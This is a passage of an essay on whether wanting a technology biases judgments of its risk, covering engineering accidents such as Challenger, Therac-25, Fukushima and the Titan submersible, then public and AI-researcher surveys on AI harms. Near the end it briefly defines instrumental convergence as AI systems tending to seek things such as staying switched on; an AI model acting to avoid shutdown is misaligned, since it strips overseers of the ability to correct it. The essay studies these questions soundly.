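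The sociologist Diane Vaughan thought accounts of the Challenger accident made too much of managers' motives. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, gradually came to see damaged O-ring seals as normal. Each time a ring came back eroded, engineers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and wrote down why. They then compared the next ring with that precedent instead of the original design. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. By her account, the people involved were following the rules, and engineers took part as much as managers did. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in such cold weather and their managers overruled them, but for years the two groups had mostly agreed that the joint was safe enough to fly.

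Vaughan's account explains the decisions about the seals well without assuming wishful thinking, because a team with nothing to gain could also gradually accept more risk if it judged every flight by the one before. It doesn't explain the figure of 1 in 100,000, which no series of 24 flights could support, or why NASA let a turbine with no cracks outweigh two with 17. The records are consistent with wishful thinking among the managers, but Feynman's other explanation, that they were promoting the shuttle to the people who funded it, fits about equally well.

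### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. Earlier models had mechanical and electrical safeguards that stopped the beam if the settings were wrong. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25, which saved some money, and relied on software instead.

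AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and the probability that it would select the wrong treatment mode at 4 in a billion. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either figure. The analysts had left out programming errors, reasoning that AECL had tested the software extensively and that software doesn't wear out. Their figures therefore covered only failures of the computer's hardware, but programming errors caused the overdoses that investigators could explain. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, for example, an operator who corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds could leave the machine with the wrong beam settings.

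When hospitals reported injuries, AECL defended the machine. After the first overdose, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the beam could come out without being spread over a wide area, and AECL replied that it could not. After the second, in Ontario, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a small switch, redesigned the parts around it, and announced that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, though they admitted that they could not be sure the switch was to blame. When a hospital in Washington state reported an injury in late 1985, AECL answered that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused it. After the next overdose, at Tyler in March 1986, AECL's engineers told the hospital that an overdose was impossible and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. Three weeks later the machine overdosed another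 patient there, and the hospital's physicist and the operator worked out how to reproduce the error.

Ignorance explains the 1983 analysis fairly well. Few engineers at the time knew how to estimate the risk of a programming error, and the software reused parts from an earlier machine with a good record. That record was misleading because the earlier machine had the same error, but its physical safeguards had hidden it. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for AECL's claim of a 100,000-fold improvement, which it made without having found the cause. Wishful thinking could produce such a claim, but so could fear of lawsuits and lost sales.

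The evidence doesn't allow much more than that. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, and that only partial information exists about how AECL developed the software and managed its quality. Some AECL employees testified under oath in a lawsuit over one of the accidents, but there was no equivalent of the Coast Guard's later inquiry into OceanGate, which held public hearings and searched company records.

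### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off the coast of Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. The plant lost the electricity it needed to cool its reactors, and three of them melted down. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which the Japanese parliament set up, found that before the accident, regulators had told power companies they didn't have to consider a long loss of all electricity because it was so improbable. The regulators had then asked the companies to write the justification for this.

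There was evidence against this judgment. According to the commission, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami there might reach 15.7 metres, while the main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. Managers doubted the earthquake assumptions behind this figure and asked for an outside study before building anything. The wave that came three years later was about 14 to 15 metres high.

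The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a man-made disaster that people could and should have foreseen. Japan had expanded nuclear power after the oil shocks of the 1970s to make its energy supply more secure, and it put the bureaucracy that promoted nuclear power in charge of regulating it. Kurokawa blamed a mindset of obedience and loyalty to the group, and thought other Japanese people in those positions might well have done the same.

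The Onagawa plant is evidence against his cultural explanation. It belonged to another Japanese company and was closer to the earthquake, but its builders had put it almost 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. They shared the culture and the national policy, and had as much to gain from nuclear power, so neither culture nor a commercial stake was enough to make people dismiss the danger.

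The commission's findings support a strategic motive better than a wishful one. TEPCO opposed stricter rules because they would have interrupted plant operations and weakened its position in lawsuits. An executive who privately thought a meltdown quite possible would have had the same reasons to deny it. But public denials can affect later beliefs. A company that has told a town a severe accident cannot happen will find it hard to hold an evacuation drill for one, or to pay for a sea wall that implies it was wrong. Its younger engineers may then never see the possibility taken seriously. By 2011, some people may have sincerely believed the plant was safe because they had been told so by others who were less sincere.

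### The Titan submersible

Titan was a small submersible with a carbon-fibre hull, in which the American company OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. On 18 June 2023 it imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, who ran the company and was piloting. According to BBC News' *Boss of Titan sub firm said*, Rush told a meeting five years earlier, which he recorded himself, that he had no desire to die and that he thought this was "one of the safest things I will ever do".

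Rush called the meeting in January 2018 because David Lochridge, his director of marine operations, had just inspected the vessel and listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. Lochridge wanted more tests of the hull before anyone dived in it. OceanGate fired him four days later. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes further warnings, including a letter that more than 20 submersible professionals signed in 2018.

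In April 2019 Karl Stanley, who ran his own deep-diving submersible, joined a test dive and heard sharp cracks from one part of the hull. The Coast Guard has published the emails he and Rush then exchanged, in *Extracted Emails Mr. Stanley in exchanges with Mr. Rush, OceanGate* (Stanley and Rush, 2019). Stanley suspected a defect. He asked Rush whether, if he had no investors, waiting customers or announced schedule, he would still take dozens of people to the Titanic before knowing what had caused the noise. Stanley was asking what someone with the same knowledge would think if they had nothing to gain, which is very close to the definition of wish-fulfilment bias.

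Rush replied that he knew better than anyone that giving in to such pressure was "the primary pitfall", and that he had taken several steps to guard against it. He said he would close the company before operating an unsafe submersible. He also told Stanley to keep his opinions to himself, saying that Stanley was not an expert on carbon fibre and hadn't seen the data. The Coast Guard dates the discovery of a large crack in the hull to an inspection in May, but Rush's email, sent on 2 June, doesn't mention one. OceanGate scrapped that hull after at least one more crewed dive. It told customers that it had cancelled the year's expedition because a ship operator had withdrawn.

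The hull that imploded was Titan's second. OceanGate had fitted it with sensors that recorded strain and sounds, and Rush had often said that they would give ample warning if the hull became noisy again after falling quiet. The hull did fall quiet in 2021. In July 2022 people on board heard a loud bang as Titan came up from its eightieth dive, and the strain readings changed afterwards. The hull was also much noisier that year than the year before. OceanGate's staff plotted strain against time instead of depth, which hid the change. The NTSB (2025), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, criticised the company's analysis of the data. The U.S. Coast Guard noted that the rise in noise was plain in the dive log, even to someone without much engineering knowledge.

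Titan has the fullest record of the four accidents, and it contains evidence for every explanation. OceanGate was short of money. Rush lent it $1.85 million in its last year, and the company left the hull uncovered in a Canadian car park for most of a winter despite a $1,750 quote for a cover. Lochridge, in testimony quoted by Good Morning America, said the company had cut costs to reach the Titanic quickly and start making a profit, though he also said he knew nothing about its finances. AP's *'All good here' Was One Of The Final Texts Sent* reports that the former engineering director, Tony Nissen, said there had "100%" been pressure to get Titan into the water. Asked whether the pressure had compromised safety, he paused for a long time and said no, then called it a difficult question because, with unlimited time and money, testing could go on forever.

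Rush was also dishonest. The Coast Guard found that he had claimed safety margins he could not support, exaggerated the number of test dives, and obtained his pilot's credential by overstating the vessel's size. Yet he seems to have believed that Titan was safe enough, because he repeatedly dived in it himself. Like the bankers who bought houses near the peak of the market, he bet on what he was telling his customers, but he bet his life. He knew that the dives carried some risk, and his customers signed waivers that mentioned death, but he would hardly have gone down for the sake of the company's cash flow if he had thought the hull likely to fail.

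Ignorance explains part of that belief, since OceanGate had lost most of its experienced engineers by 2023. It doesn't explain why Rush ignored a warning sign he had named himself, or why he left the post of engineering director empty that year after an earlier director had blocked an expedition. The Coast Guard concluded that money, operational demands and overconfidence had driven him to keep diving. In June 2019, four years before the accident, his friend Stanley had guessed at another motive. He thought that any pressure Rush gave in to would be of his own making rather than financial, and would come partly from ego and the desire to do what people had said was impossible.

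### The pause in recombinant DNA research

People who want a technology don't always play down its dangers. The biologists who first learned to join DNA from different species warned that the work could be dangerous. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: putting genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into bacteria that didn't already have them, and putting DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. They worried that such bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease, because the usual host for the DNA was a relative of bacteria that live in the human gut.

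They had a lot to lose, because several of them were leaders in the new field. Berg had already put off his own experiment with a monkey virus. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under strict precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules the following year.

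The danger turned out to be much smaller than many had feared. In one test, published in 1979, researchers put the DNA of a virus that easily infects mice into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The viral DNA proved far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health began to relax its rules that year and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In the decades since, laboratories and drug companies have used the technique widely, for instance to make insulin, without causing any known epidemic. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later said he regretted it.

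The biologists may not have overestimated the risk. Their letter gave no probability, and someone who thinks a danger unlikely can still reasonably wait a few months to learn more when the harm could be severe and hard to reverse. Pausing also served some of their interests. They would have been the first exposed to a dangerous microbe. Some also feared that the public would impose harsher rules if scientists did not act first, and by moving early they kept most of the decisions in their own hands. Still, they stopped work they badly wanted to do because of a hazard nobody had yet observed, so wanting a technology doesn't always lead people to dismiss its dangers.

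### The millennium bug

Many warnings about a technology come from people who don't especially want it, or who earn money by fixing it. In the 1990s, engineers realised that computers that stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900, and that this might shut down banks, power stations and air traffic control. Edward Yardeni, the chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities, put the chance of a global recession at 70%. The research firm Gartner expected repairs to cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide.

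When the year 2000 arrived, computers made scattered mistakes and no disaster followed. The repairs were presumably part of the reason, so the lack of a disaster doesn't show that the warnings were wrong. Better evidence comes from Italy and Russia, which had spent relatively little on repairs and also had few problems. This suggests that the worst forecasts were too pessimistic. The comparison is imperfect, because both countries relied less on computers than the United States did and benefited from corrections that software companies had already made for other customers.

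The motives behind these warnings are as hard to determine as those behind the estimates made before the accidents. Consultants profited from alarm, and forecasters with frightening numbers got a lot of attention. But the banks that paid for the repairs gained nothing from alarm. Their managers may have reasoned like the engineer who reports the high end of her range because a missed fault would cost far more than an unnecessary repair.

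### Missing successes and hindsight

The four accidents are famous because people died or had to leave their homes. Inquiries into accidents will find confident estimates and ignored warnings even if nobody is biased. Suppose that the makers of 10,000 machines each correctly put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000. Ten of the machines would fail, and investigators would find that each one's maker had called it safe. Suppose also that an employee had written a worried memo about six of those ten, and about 30% of the rest. The memos would be real evidence of danger, since they were twice as common before disasters. But 2,997 of the 3,003 memos would be about machines that never failed, so a manager who ignored one would see no disaster 99.8% of the time.

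Confident risk estimates that turn out to be right don't lead to inquiries. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that built it, answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. These physicists had waited years for the machine, rejected outsiders' warnings and put the danger at practically nothing, much like the people described in accident reports. But they had a better argument, and the collider has since run for years without harming anyone.

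Leaving out the successes also misled people before the Challenger accident. The night before the launch, engineers and managers discussed whether cold weather damaged the O-rings, and looked mainly at flights with damage. Some of those had launched in cold weather and some in warm, so temperature didn't seem to matter. The presidential commission later added the flights without damage. Rings had been damaged on all 4 flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only 3 of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer.

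Looking at what happened after the accident that made a case famous reduces the problem. The shuttle flew 110 more times after Challenger, and Columbia and its crew were lost on one of those flights, in 2003. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle in 110 flights would have been about 1 in 900. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 fits much better, even though NASA had redesigned the boosters after Challenger. There is no comparable later record for OceanGate or AECL.

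Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Hindsight may also have affected the engineers at Marshall, because Feynman interviewed them after the accident, when 1 in 300 was easier to believe than a month before. Witnesses also have reputations to protect. OceanGate had fired both Lochridge and Nissen, and Rush had died and couldn't give his side. The Coast Guard itself might have helped to prevent the disaster it was investigating, since another agency had tried to email it about Lochridge's complaint in 2018.

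Documents from before an accident are more reliable on this point. NASA's officials wrote that success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" in February 1985, and Stanley's emails are from 2019, so hindsight can't have influenced either. It can still influence which documents people go back and read. To find out how often such confidence is misplaced, researchers would have to collect safety estimates from all projects of a certain kind before knowing how any of them ended, much as planners correct forecasts for large projects by starting from a list of past ones. Until somebody does this for experimental submersibles, we won't know how many other builders received an email like Stanley's and were right to ignore it.

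## Surveys and experiments on how the public judges AI

People who don't build AI may still want what it offers, but many dislike or fear it. In a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, 39% of American adults said that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% the year before, and 52% said that it does equal amounts of each, so at most 9% thought that it does more good than harm. Wanting AI is therefore unlikely to be the main influence on how the public judges its dangers, though it may affect some people. Fear or dislike could also distort judgment.

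### Risk, benefit and approval

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about 71 things that AI might do or become within ten years, from diagnosing illness to being a member of the family. Each person rated a random 15 of these on how likely, risky and useful they were, and how positive or negative they would be for that person.

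On average, respondents thought the developments they saw as riskier were less useful, with a correlation of −0.52 across the 71 developments. People who saw more risk in AI in general also saw less benefit in it, with a correlation of −0.64 across people. Real differences between the developments could explain the first correlation, but they explain the second less easily, because everyone's 15 developments came from the same list.

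Benefit predicted approval better than risk did. Across the developments, approval correlated at 0.90 with usefulness and −0.80 with risk, and usefulness also had the larger effect in a regression that included both. The affect heuristic could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that people weigh benefits and risks before deciding whether they approve. Respondents also rated how harmful each development would be for society, but Brauner and colleagues left these ratings out because they correlated at 0.93 with the risk ratings. Many respondents may have answered both questions from one general impression of danger. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, which used the same method, warns that such quick ratings capture feelings more than careful thought.

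Brauner and colleagues found no sign that people expected what they wanted. Respondents rated criminal misuse of AI the second most likely development, after self-driving cars, and the worst. The correlation between approval and expectation across the developments was 0.05, and people who approved of AI more did not expect more of them to happen. However, a person who likes AI may expect more of the good developments and fewer of the bad ones, and the two would cancel out in an average. A better test would check, for each development, whether the people who welcome it also expect it more. Brauner and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could run this test.

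*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports, for a set of 100 applications, that people with more experience of AI tend to see less risk in it. The typical correlation between experience of an application and acceptance of it was 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for uses by organisations. Users may have learned that the application works, or may have started using it because they already liked it. The second explanation fits the lower figure for organisations, since people often can't choose whether an employer or a public office uses AI on them. But experience and acceptance were still correlated for those uses, so choice is probably not the whole explanation.

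### My job and other people's jobs

Many Americans expect AI to eliminate other people's jobs but not their own. GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* reports a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities in general, but only 30% of employed people feared that it would make their own job obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at the university, told TechSpot that people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it.

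These answers are consistent with each other. If everyone knew that AI would eliminate one job in ten, they should all predict fewer jobs and, on average, put the chance of losing their own at 10%. By that standard, workers might be worrying too much about their own jobs. For a fair comparison, a survey would ask each worker how likely her job is to disappear within ten years and what share of jobs like hers will. If translators put their own risk at 20% on average but expected 40% of translators' jobs to disappear, they would be too optimistic about themselves or too pessimistic about their colleagues.

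The gap had not clearly narrowed by 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer jobs in general rose from 56% to 70% in a year, and the share fearing for their own job rose from 21% to 30%. The difference between them therefore grew from 35 to 40 percentage points, although fear for one's own job grew faster in proportion. Other polls also found both kinds of worry increasing:

- Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* puts the share of adults who expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years at 64% in 2024 and 71% in 2026. Among adults under 30 it rose from 61% to 73%, according to Pew Research Center (2026).
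- Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year.
- In another Gallup poll, which LatestLY covered, 18% of workers thought it likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15%.

The size of the gap also depends on whom pollsters ask and how. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports that 49% of workers earning under $50,000 thought they *could* lose their job to AI. Someone who puts the chance at 5% can agree that they could lose their job and still consider it unlikely.

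People presumably wanted to keep their jobs as much in 2025 as in 2026, so a change in their wishes can't explain the rise in worry. News about AI is a more plausible cause. Even if wishful thinking lowered people's estimates of the risk, those estimates still rose.

### Reading a table about AI

In two German experiments, with 1,692 and 2,464 participants, attitudes to AI affected whether people read a simple table correctly. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, gave participants made-up results on parking permits, car safety and predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend.

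Hemesath and Tepe showed some participants a table in which conventional cars had a dangerous fault on 75 of 298 test drives (25%) and self-driving cars on 21 of 128 (16%). The self-driving cars were safer, but a hasty reader could miss this because conventional cars had completed more drives without a fault. Other participants saw the same figures with the labels swapped, so that conventional cars were safer. Some saw the figures labelled "A" and "B", with no mention of AI.

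Attitudes to AI made a large difference to how often people chose the right answer when one of the labels was AI, but no difference when the labels were neutral. For parking permits, people whose attitudes strongly favoured the right answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw neutral labels, and those whose attitudes strongly opposed it were over 20 points less likely. The results for cars were similar. For reoffending, unwelcome results lowered accuracy but welcome ones didn't raise it. Whether people wanted stricter regulation of AI mattered much less, except for reoffending.

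This is good evidence of motivated reasoning in the broad sense, but weaker evidence of wish-fulfilment bias. The attitude questions covered worries that AI makes mistakes, as well as feelings about it. Someone who already believes that self-driving cars are unreliable may doubt one table that shows otherwise, and Hemesath and Tepe accept that this can be reasonable, although participants were asked to judge from the table. Only 52% of the answers about parking permits were right, close to the 50% expected by chance, so many people may have been guessing, and their attitudes may have decided the guess.

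The main estimates also combine people who liked AI with people who disliked it, so they show that attitudes mattered, but not whether liking AI distorted judgment more than disliking it did.

### Predictions that people don't want to believe

*Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018) tested whether people resist a prediction about AI when it follows from their own assumptions. Participants chose from a list how human intelligence compared with that of computers, and then how fast computers were improving. Meikle worked out what their answers implied. Someone who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers, and that computers became 50% more intelligent each year, was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans.

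The 802 participants rated their agreement with the result from 1 to 7, averaging 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. The gap was wider among the 318 who had chosen a growth rate of at least 50% (4.31 against 4.89). In *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (University of Kansas), Meikle says that people think AI won't surpass humans because they want humans to remain superior.

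All four averages are above the middle of the scale, so participants accepted the unwelcome conclusion less readily but did not reject it on the whole. The difference may also have a cause other than wishful thinking, since anyone who thinks computers already outdo chimpanzees will find it easier to believe that computers will be far ahead of chimpanzees in 50 years.

In another experiment, 639 people rated how much they agreed with predictions such as that machines will be able to do most of today's human tasks by 2060. Some versions added that this would free people to pursue their passions, and others that it would cause mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.15 with the pleasant versions, 3.66 with the unpleasant ones and 4.16 when no consequence was mentioned. People could have disagreed with the unemployment version because they expected new jobs to replace the old ones, without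 doubting what the machines will do. The result for the pleasant versions is harder to explain. A prediction with two parts can't be more likely than either part alone, so adding a pleasant consequence should have lowered agreement a little. Hope may have offset that effect, or people may have overlooked the rule.

If Meikle is right, people who dread powerful AI will underestimate how capable it will become, and people who long for it may overestimate this. Their wishes would then push their estimates of whether such AI will arrive and whether it would cause a catastrophe in opposite directions. Suppose an enthusiast thinks superhuman AI has an 80% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. A sceptic who dreads it puts both chances at 20%, so the two people arrive at the same overall risk of 4%.

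### Misjudging AI without a wish

People can underestimate AI's progress even if they don't want it to be slow, because they underestimate exponential growth in general. Meikle asked people to guess, without calculating, how much $1 in a bank would grow to at various interest rates. At 50% a year for 40 years, the answer is about $11 million, and all 82 people asked this question guessed too low. Most people would like more money, so wishful thinking should have raised their guesses.

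Meikle expected this exponential growth bias and the dislike of unwelcome predictions to reinforce each other. In another experiment with 909 people, participants agreed less with a forecast in which machines replaced workers (3.48) than with one in which machines helped them (4.09), but the gap did not differ significantly between slow and fast growth. Ordinary people also did not always expect slow progress. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do most human jobs by 2040, whereas experts in an earlier survey had said 2045.

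People can also credit AI with abilities they have no evidence for. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, told participants that an AI had predicted whether they would take one box or two. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Yet 41% of participants took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel had decided the contents. In a larger experiment, the figures were over 40% and about 15%. Naito and Shirado conclude that people who think AI can predict them come to consider only the futures in which its prediction is right.

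Wishes don't seem to explain this. People's feelings about AI were unrelated to their choices, and in imagined situations such as a job interview, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI. In the larger experiment, participants estimated that the AI was right about 62% of the time, although they had no information about its accuracy and it made no real predictions. If a survey found such confidence among people who use AI a lot, researchers could easily mistake it for wishful thinking.

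### Other biases to test

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, describe about twenty known biases that might affect how people judge advanced AI. These effects are hypotheses, and most of the evidence for them comes from research on other topics.

The ostrich effect, a tendency to avoid bad news, does involve a wish. People might skip reports about AI failures because they find them upsetting. Normalcy bias, the expectation that life will go on as usual despite warnings, could make people equally calm without any wish. The availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, could lead to error in either direction. Human extinction may seem unlikely because nobody remembers it happening, but it may seem likely to somebody who has just watched a film about killer robots.

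Roy-Stang and Davies suggest ways to test several of these ideas. To see whether people overestimate their control over AI, researchers could have them play a game with AIs that follow instructions 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, and then ask how much control they had. In another experiment, people would read headlines that put the risk of extinction at 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, or that promised cures for most diseases, and rate their feelings about AI before and after. Neither design varies what people want. To test for the ostrich effect, researchers could promise a year's free use of an AI assistant to people chosen by lottery, and see whether the winners avoided alarming articles about it more than the losers did.

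On optimism and pessimism in general, Roy-Stang and Davies draw no conclusion, because both vary so much between people and situations.

### Does dislike inflate risk?

People who dislike AI see more risk in it, but the affect heuristic may explain this better than wish-fulfilment bias. The affect heuristic would make all of AI's dangers look larger to them, whereas wish-fulfilment bias would make a danger look smaller to someone who dreads it. A translator who dislikes AI might overestimate how often it makes dangerous mistakes in hospitals but underestimate the chance that it will replace her. If a survey asked her only how risky AI is, her answer would combine the two errors. Wish-fulfilment bias could raise her estimate if, for example, she had campaigned for a ban and wanted events to prove her right.

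There is little direct evidence that dislike raises estimates of risk. In the experiments on nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, telling people that a technology had few benefits didn't make them think it riskier. Hemesath and Tepe's results suggest that attitudes affect how people read evidence about AI, but the researchers didn't assign those attitudes. Thinking a technology risky may also lead people to dislike it, since someone who learns that a chatbot gives bad medical advice has reason to do both. To find out whether the dislike or the judgment of risk comes first, researchers would have to question the same people about AI several times, as Krizan, Miller and Johar did with voters in 2008.

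## Surveys and forecasts by AI researchers

AI researchers' careers depend on AI's success, and some own shares in companies that build it. If wish-fulfilment bias affects their judgment, they should expect progress sooner than it comes and give low odds of harm, and those with the most to gain should give the lowest odds.

This assumes that AI researchers want AI to advance quickly, but many don't. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Meikle's experiments suggest that a researcher who dreads such systems might expect them to arrive later than they will. A researcher who has warned about them in public might overestimate the danger. Averaging all researchers' estimates could hide biases in both directions.

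### How much harm do they expect?

In December 2024 AI Impacts, a California research group, surveyed 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It released the results in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of most of its power, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

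A University College London survey, carried out about five months earlier, seems to have produced very different results. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed replies from 4,260 people who had written papers on AI. When asked for their biggest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risks, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. In answer to another question, 87% said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

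The same researcher could give both sets of answers. She might put the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance that AI will flood elections with false stories at 95%, and name the false stories as her main worry. How the London researchers sorted the answers also matters. They put worries about keeping AI under human control in a separate category, which had 4% of the answers, though many people who fear extinction think it would happen through losing control of AI.

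The two teams disagree about whether to ask researchers for probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys, replies in its *FAQ* that governments already rely on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than unacknowledged ones. She also says that the numbers are rough and that individual researchers must be fairly inaccurate, since their answers differ so much.

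Small changes in wording can have large effects on these forecasts. In 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some of their 2,778 respondents when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task, and the combined estimate was a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could take over every occupation, and the date for the same odds was 2116. The two dates should be close, since occupations are made up of tasks. The questions were assigned at random, so differences between the groups in wishes or knowledge can't explain the 69-year gap.

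Estimates of the probability of extinction may be just as sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace describes a study in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. She doubts that this undermines the AI Impacts results, because someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001% would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right for answers of 5%, but it leaves open which form of the question gets closer to what people believe.

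### Who answers the survey

Surveys can also mislead because most people ignore them. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If half of them put the risk at 10% or more, the share of all those invited who held that view could be anywhere from 7.5%, if every non-respondent disagreed, to 92.5%, if every non-respondent agreed. The London team's survey is more exposed to this problem, since the replies it analysed came from 4.3% of the people invited.

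*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much a self-selected group's estimates can differ from other people's. Attendees at the event, held at Harvard University, answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their median estimate of the risk was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers. Part of the difference may come from slightly changed wording and two more years of progress in AI, but people who fear AI are also more likely to attend such an event.

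AI Impacts took several steps to avoid over-representing researchers who were worried about AI. Its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, not risk, and it paid respondents about $50 each. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines provide the best check, because they had no strong reason to answer a survey to raise the alarm. Their median estimate was also 5%.

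We can't tell from this whether 5% or 10% is too low. A researcher who says 10% could still be wishfully optimistic if she would say 30% without a career in AI. Comparing researchers with outsiders helps a little. Only 9% of the researchers in the London survey thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier survey, as we would expect if wishes influenced the researchers' judgement. But the two groups largely agreed about the harms, and both chose disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime as the top three. They differed much more about the benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers, compared with 36% of the public, thought that AI could have no positive impact on people's lives.

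O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and others, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. This suggests that researchers can want AI for its benefits without denying its dangers.

### Do researchers with more at stake see less danger?

Toxicologists in industry trusted evidence of cancer in animals less than those in universities did, but AI researchers show no such clear split. When AI Impacts compared researchers in industry and academia in 2023, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar outcome was at least 5% in both groups. Smaller differences could still exist, because many people give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median may not move until many of them change their answers.

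*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. People in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27). But they agreed slightly less that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (2.71 against 2.93) and that safety work often wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). Fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, so chance could easily explain these small differences.

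Safety researchers gave much more distinct answers, averaging 1.57 on whether the risks are overstated. There were only about ten of them, and most had done the same AI safety fellowship. Their jobs may give them a stake in the danger being real, but people who already feared AI are also the most likely to apply for such a fellowship.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about the theory of AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Learning the arguments may make people worry, worried people may read more about them, or people who love building AI may avoid reading what might spoil their enjoyment. Among the scientists and citizens questioned about nuclear waste, those who knew more were less concerned,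 but their knowledge was about radiation rather than theories of how a waste store might fail. Similarly, the safety researchers knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than other experts did.

In the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher, so familiarity can't explain most of the concern.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found a different split between companies and universities. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. Twenty of the 25 called this automation one of the most severe and urgent risks. Company researchers, who had more at stake, thus expected AI to become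 more powerful, as wish-fulfilment bias would predict, but that did not make them dismiss the danger. They may also have seen evidence that academics hadn't, since companies test their models before releasing them.

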